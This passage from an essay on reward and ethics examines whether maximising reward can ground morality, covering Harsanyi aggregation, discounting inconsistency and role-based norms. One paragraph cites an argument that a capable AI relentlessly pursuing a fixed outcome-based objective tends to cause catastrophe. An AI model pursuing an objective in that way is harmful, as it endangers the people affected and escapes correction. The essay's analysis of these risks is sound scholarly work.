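### From "is" to "ought"

Even if we knew exactly what rewards people, we would only know what they are like, not what they should do. Defining "good" as "leading to reward" would close this gap, but then it would make no sense to ask whether a rewarding act is good, which people do ask. A man who enjoys humiliating his staff may wonder whether it is wrong, even though he already knows he enjoys it.

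Taha reports that Sutton and Haas described motives as involuntary, since someone who likes pizza can't simply decide to dislike it. The man may likewise be unable to stop enjoying his staff's embarrassment, but he can still decide to leave them alone. A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that he must then find something else more rewarding, such as a clear conscience. That might explain how he manages to stop, but it wouldn't give a reason why he should.

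The same difficulty arises for whole societies. Taha suggests that changing views on gender equality reflect an evolving reward system. Perhaps people once won approval for treating women as unequal and later won it for treating them as equals. But this would explain a change away from equality just as well. Anyone who thinks the change was an improvement needs a standard other than what people found rewarding at the time.

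Haas's position leaves room for such a standard. The philosopher Joshua May had cited evidence that people consider consequences, personal harm and other factors when they make moral judgments, and took this to show that moral thinking relies on inference from rules. In *Valuation mechanisms in moral cognition* (2019), Haas replied that the brain's general mechanisms for assigning value could explain the evidence instead. Even if one of them is right about how people reach moral judgments, that would not settle which judgments are correct. *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a seminar by Haas, similarly distinguishes whether artificial agents can have moral cognition from whether designers should give it to them.

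However, the errors that Haas mentioned don't by themselves show that reward is the wrong standard, because a reward maximiser can make mistakes too. A woman who lies to spare her friend's feelings may fail to foresee that he will find out, and a better value function would correct this mistake. But a man who has learned to enjoy excluding foreigners from his club may predict his future rewards perfectly and still be wrong to find exclusion rewarding. Haas's argument works against Sutton's view only if some moral errors are like this man's, since we can't correct such errors by helping people to maximise their own rewards more skilfully.

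### Turning a duty into a reward

Many moral rules seem to apply no matter what a person would gain by breaking them. A defender of the reward hypothesis can represent such a rule in the reward by adding a penalty for breaking it. Suppose the penalty for breaking a promise is 10. A woman who has promised to meet a friend for dinner will keep her promise if the alternative is a film that would give her a reward of 3, but she will break it to rescue a drowning child if the penalty for the child's death is 1,000. Most people treat ordinary promises this way, as mattering a great deal but less than some other things.

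Absolute duties are harder to represent. Someone who holds that she must never break a promise, whatever the benefit, has a strict priority like the ambulance dispatcher's, and no finite penalty can fully represent it. With an infinite penalty, almost every action would have an expected reward of minus infinity, because almost anything she does carries some tiny chance of making her break a promise, and she could not use the reward to choose between those actions.

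A rule can also forbid a person to break one promise even to prevent five others from being broken. For example, a plumber has promised to collect a friend from the airport on Thursday and to visit five customers on Friday, but her van is about to fail. If she takes it to the garage on Thursday, she breaks her promise to her friend. If she drives to the airport instead, the van will stop working that night and she will break her promises to all five customers. With a penalty of 10 for each broken promise, she incurs 10 by going to the garage and 50 by going to the airport. Maximising reward therefore means going to the garage, but the rule requires her to go to the airport.

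The defender could try to fix this by penalising only the first promise she breaks. If γ is 0.9 per day, breaking a promise on Thursday lowers her total discounted reward by 10 and breaking one on Friday lowers it by only 9, so she goes to the airport. But after breaking one promise, she would have no reason to keep any promise again.

A better repair is to penalise her only for breaking promises that she could still keep. On Friday she has no van, so she can't reach her customers and isn't penalised. Going to the airport now carries no penalty, as the rule requires. But she could escape any promise by first making it impossible to keep. If she didn't feel like working on Friday, she could pour sugar into the fuel tank on Thursday night.

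The defender could count sabotage as breaking a promise, but the woman who drives to the airport to collect her friend also knowingly disables the van. The obvious difference is that the saboteur wants the van to fail, while she would be glad if it kept going. So the reward has to depend on intentions as well as on actions and their results. This may be possible if the woman's history includes her thoughts, but the reward is then nothing like a simple penalty for broken promises.

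When other people's promises are involved, the defender has to decide whose breaches count. Suppose the plumber could stop five other people from breaking their promises by breaking one of her own. She should break it if her reward penalises everyone's broken promises equally, but keep it if her reward penalises only her own. The second reward fits the rule that people should keep their own promises, but her neighbour would then need a different reward, one that penalises only his breaches. Everyone would have a different reward, so there would be no single total that they could all work together to increase.

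In each of these repairs, we knew what the rule required and adjusted the reward to match. That is a fair way to defend the modelling claim, but it isn't enough to defend the normative claim. If the plumber must know her duties before anyone can write down her reward, she can't learn those duties from an instruction to maximise reward.

### Reasons that don't disappear

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) compare rewards with what philosophers call reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action. In the example of the promised dinner, the child's danger is a reason to go into the water, and the promise is a reason to go to the restaurant. The danger outweighs the promise but doesn't cancel it. The promise still helps to explain why the woman should apologise to her friend afterwards, even though she did the right thing.

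Knoks and Slavkovik see two problems with treating a reward as a reason for an action. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, but the agent gets only one reward for taking it in a given situation. Reasons also come in different kinds, so we should expect them to be more than numbers that can always be added together. A similar problem arises if we treat the reward as a measure of how good the action is. Going for a run is good for a person's health but bad because it is uncomfortable, and a single reward allows an action to be good or bad in only one respect.

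A single reward can still select the right action. It can even lead the woman to apologise, because her history includes the missed dinner and the reward can penalise her for saying nothing about it. But she couldn't explain herself with the total alone. Her friend would not be satisfied to hear that missing dinner had scored highest. Knoks and Slavkovik make the same complaint about artificial agents that can justify a decision only by saying that it maximised the reward. A natural response is to record the parts as well as the total. The woman could then give the child's danger and the promise as her reasons, and use the sum only to decide between them.

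Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give an agent several moral rewards in a strict order of priority. Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to a single reward because it allows for different kinds of moral reason, but they object that it gives those reasons the same relative importance in every situation. Saving a child from drowning matters more than keeping a dinner date, but in other situations a promise may matter more than a child's welfare.

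A single total handles this objection better than the ordered list does. Suppose a scraped knee subtracts 1 from the total, a broken promise 10 and a drowning 1,000. The woman will miss a promised dinner to prevent the drowning, but she won't abandon a friend she has promised to drive to hospital because a child has scraped his knee. If she followed an ordered list that put children's welfare first, she would stop for the knee. With a single reward, then, which reason prevails can depend on how much is at stake. The objection to a single reward is that somebody has to supply the numbers, and people may disagree about them or think that no numbers are right.

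Knoks and Slavkovik also want to keep morality separate from self-interest. In one system they describe, programmers trained the video game character Pac-Man to do well without eating ghosts, with avoiding ghosts standing for ethical behaviour. They used one policy that pursued points and another derived from demonstrations of good behaviour. But the rewards behind the second policy still combined ordinary game rewards with penalties for eating ghosts. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there was no purely moral standard for judging what Pac-Man did. A person who runs her business by a single total of profit and honesty has a similar problem. Lying may increase the total when the profit is high enough, but she can't tell from the total whether the lie was morally justified or merely lucrative.

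A purely moral reward isn't enough either. In a 2016 paper by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, an imaginary agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing to do is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, and killing earns 3 if killing is. The best policy is to ask a companion first and then do whatever the companion recommends. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that this makes killing three people morally right in one of the two cases. Even an agent that maximises its reward perfectly behaves well only if it has the right reward.

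### Adding up what people want

When a group has to decide something, its members usually want different things. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to tell them how to combine their preferences. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it as follows. Suppose that each member's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the preferences of the group. Suppose also that whenever every member is indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant:

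V(group) = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

An example with two people, Alice and Bob, shows why the group has to add up its members' utilities. Under plan A, each of them gets a utility of 5. Under plan B, a coin toss decides which of them gets 10, and the other gets 0. Both expect 5 under either plan, so both are indifferent, and the group must be too. By the axioms, the group also values the coin toss at the average of its two results. The value of 5 each must therefore be halfway between the value of 10 for Alice alone and the value of 10 for Bob alone. A weighted sum always meets this requirement, but a rule that gave extra value to equality would not.

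This is also the most controversial consequence of the theorem. Under plan B, either Alice or Bob is certain to end up with nothing, and many people would choose plan A for that reason. A supporter of Harsanyi can reply that if Alice and Bob dislike inequality, their utilities should already reflect it, and they would no longer be indifferent between the plans. If neither minds, it is less clear why anyone should object on their behalf. But someone who thinks inequality is unfair even when its victims accept it will have to reject one of the theorem's assumptions.

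The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. Suppose a household robot is deciding what to cook for the couple.

| Meal | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Equal weights | Double weight for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 10 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Pasta | 5 | 6 | 11 | 17 |

The robot should cook curry if Alice and Bob get equal weight, and pasta if Bob gets double weight. But the units of a utility are arbitrary, and Bob's choices don't show how much his pleasure in pasta amounts to on Alice's scale. The couple have to make that comparison on other grounds before equal weights can be meaningful or fair.

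The weights can be negative. Pitis keeps the assumption about indifference weak enough to allow for a sociopath. If everyone else is indifferent between two options, a group may reasonably prefer the one the sociopath dislikes. A stronger assumption, that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer, would rule out negative weights.

Another assumption is that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob both want to put their savings into a café. She is sure it will succeed by selling tea, he is sure it will succeed by selling coffee, and each thinks the other's drink would ruin it. They agree to invest, but only because at least one of them is wrong. Pitis suggests using the probabilities of whoever is combining the preferences, such as a well-informed adviser. The adviser would then serve the preferences Alice and Bob would have if they shared the adviser's beliefs,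 which may differ from the preferences they express.

Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports the normative claim only for groups that accept all its assumptions. Such a group has to maximise a sum, and doing so avoids the circular preferences that majority voting can produce. But a group may care more about equality, or about each member having an equal say, than about satisfying the assumptions.

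### Patient and impatient people

Pitis shows another difficulty when people discount the future at different rates. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. The robot has time to help either Alice, who would gain 1, or Bob, who would gain 1.5. If the robot gives Alice and Bob equal weight, the better choice depends on how far in the future the gains are.

| When the help arrives | Alice's discounted gain | Bob's discounted gain | Better choice |
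|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1.5 | Help Bob |
| After one step | 0.9 | 0.75 | Help Alice |
| After two steps | 0.81 | 0.375 | Help Alice |

If each step is a day, the robot plans on Monday to help Alice on Wednesday. On Wednesday, it adds up the gains again and helps Bob. No Markov reward with a single fixed discount factor γ matches both judgments. If helping Alice earns a reward of a and helping Bob earns b, the robot's choice on Wednesday requires b > a, but its plan on Monday requires γ²a > γ²b, which means a > b.

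The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let D₁ be the amount by which one future is better than another for Alice, and D₂ the amount by which it is better for Bob. When both futures are one step away, those differences shrink to 0.9D₁ and 0.5D₂. If the group has its own discount factor γ, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights for Alice and Bob, then

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂) = 0.9w₁D₁ + 0.5w₂D₂

When Bob is indifferent between the two futures, D₂ is 0 and γ has to be 0.9. When Alice is indifferent, D₁ is 0 and γ has to be 0.5, so no single γ works in both cases. Pitis proves more generally that if discount factors can differ, no group preference can satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions, give every member some influence and also be dynamically consistent. A group is dynamically consistent if what it now prefers to do tomorrow is what it will prefer when tomorrow comes.

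A single person with two aims can have the same problem. Pitis gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. Play brings 0.5, but she discounts future play by 0.5 a day. Work brings 0.3, and she discounts it by only 0.9. Adding the two aims together gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
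| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But by the same calculation, the best plan tomorrow will be to play for one more day, and the same will be true every day after that. If she chooses the best plan each day, she will play for ever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis's solution is to let the weights depend on the past. Each day, the weight on each aim shrinks by that aim's discount factor. After her first day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is now worth

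(0.5 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.9 × 3) = 2.68

and starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so she starts work. The reward is no longer Markov in terms of the original situation, but she needs to remember only one extra number for each aim. By Wednesday, the robot's weights would be 0.81 for Alice and 0.25 for Bob, and it would help Alice as planned.

The drawback of this consistency is that the first day's preferences govern every later day. After ten days, Bob's weight is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and Alice's is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The robot would then choose a gain of 1 for Alice over a gain of 300 for Bob. Bob might object that although he was willing on the first day to neglect his distant future, he is now living in it. Pitis similarly argues that people today should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences.

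As a compromise, Pitis proposes "historical discounting", which mixes the old weights with fresh ones at each step. A person who keeps most of the old weights can follow a plan for a while and still change it eventually. In one version of the work example, she gradually comes to value occasional play. If she sticks to her original plan for ever, she never plays again, and the plan is worth 3.2 by the first day's standards. If she keeps 90% of the old weights at each step, she plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This is worth 3.105 by the same standards, so being able to change her plan lowers its value only slightly.

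Pitis says that some of the choices involved are normative and leaves them open, including the choice of the group's discount factor. Requiring everyone to use the same discount factor, as Harsanyi's theorem requires them to use the same probabilities, would solve the mathematical problem. But it may be harder to justify, because Bob's preference for having his pleasures early may not be a mistake in the way that a wrong estimate of the chance of rain would be.

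### Putting a number on a decision

Governments and organisations often have to make decisions before philosophers settle the weights. Suppose a town council has £4 million for road safety. It can spend it all on one barrier that would save one life over the next ten years, or on four £1 million crossings that would each save one life in that time. Choosing the barrier would mean three more deaths, which the council might never notice if it refused to put lives and costs into figures.

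Figures also make a decision easier to challenge. If the council favours the barrier because it would protect a school, it could give more weight to children's lives. Residents could then see that it was treating one child as worth more than four adults, and say whether they agreed. They would have much less to argue with if the council only said that it had considered everything carefully. Using the same weights across town would also stop the council from quietly spending more on the streets where its members live.

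Judging people by a number can change what they care about. Imagine a librarian whose council judges her by how many books she lends. She buys more thrillers and stops collecting local records, which perhaps three historians use each year. At first she knows the library is getting worse and goes along with it to keep her job. Ten years later, she sincerely thinks a good library lends a lot of books. An economist who inferred her preferences from her choices would find that the council's measure matched them perfectly. But the closer the match, the less the council could learn from her preferences about whether it had chosen a good measure.

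The harm a bad measure does also depends on how hard someone pursues it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) that a sufficiently capable AI system tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues a fixed objective based only on outcomes, while simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. A librarian does not have that level of capability, and she can also hear complaints from the historians. A council can reasonably use lending figures as one piece of evidence about a library without telling anyone to maximise them.

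### Roles instead of totals

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against treating the good of a group as the total of its members' preferences. They write about AI systems, but much of their argument applies to anyone who acts on behalf of others. They hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, as the librarian did when she adopted the council's idea of a good library. They also argue that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory provides no test of which preferences are acceptable.

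They also have practical objections. Maximising the combined preferences of many people requires an unmanageable amount of computation, and it gives people a reason to lie. If Bob tells the robot that pasta is worth 8 to him instead of 6, the total for pasta rises to 13 and he gets pasta instead of curry. Alice can then exaggerate how much she likes curry, and soon the numbers no longer reflect what either of them likes.

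Instead, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those norms. Different systems would follow different norms, as people in different jobs do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept learning a reward from people's choices, but only in narrow tasks where people are willing to put their values on one scale.

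A judge's role shows how following such norms can differ from maximising total reward. Suppose an unpopular man is on trial for a crime he didn't commit. Each of 1,000 townspeople would gain 1 unit of reward from his conviction, and he would lose 500, so convicting him would raise the total by 500. But a judge's role requires her to consider the evidence and ignore how pleased the town would be. The townspeople's interests do matter when they decide what rules judges should follow, and each of them then has a reason to insist on evidence, since any of them might be on trial one day.

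A defender of totals can say that the sum leaves out the harm done when people can't trust the courts. Each of them might lose 2, and the total would then favour acquittal, but the man's safety would depend on whether anyone found out that he was innocent. A better defence is to use the total to choose between rules instead of verdicts. Convicting people only on the evidence probably does more good over a century than any other rule, so a judge who follows it may be doing what a maximiser would want. Both sides would then want her to follow the rule, one because it produces the best results and the other because the accused man could have accepted it.

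Norms also leave some decisions open. An administrator whose role is to treat patients fairly, with one bed and two patients who need it, still has to compare their needs somehow. People can disagree about the norms themselves, and those with more power tend to do better in negotiations. Children and people not yet born can't negotiate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a decisive argument, and describe their paper as a critical review and a research agenda.

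Sutton's picture of society is closer to theirs than his remark about good and evil might suggest. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, in another session of the Toronto conference, Sutton pointed out that people with different goals still find common ground. He thought that AI agents could likewise live peacefully with humans without sharing all their goals. On this view, each person could be maximising a reward without anyone maximising a reward for society as a whole. For example, Alice and Bob could take turns to choose dinner without ever working out how much her curry is worth compared with his pasta.
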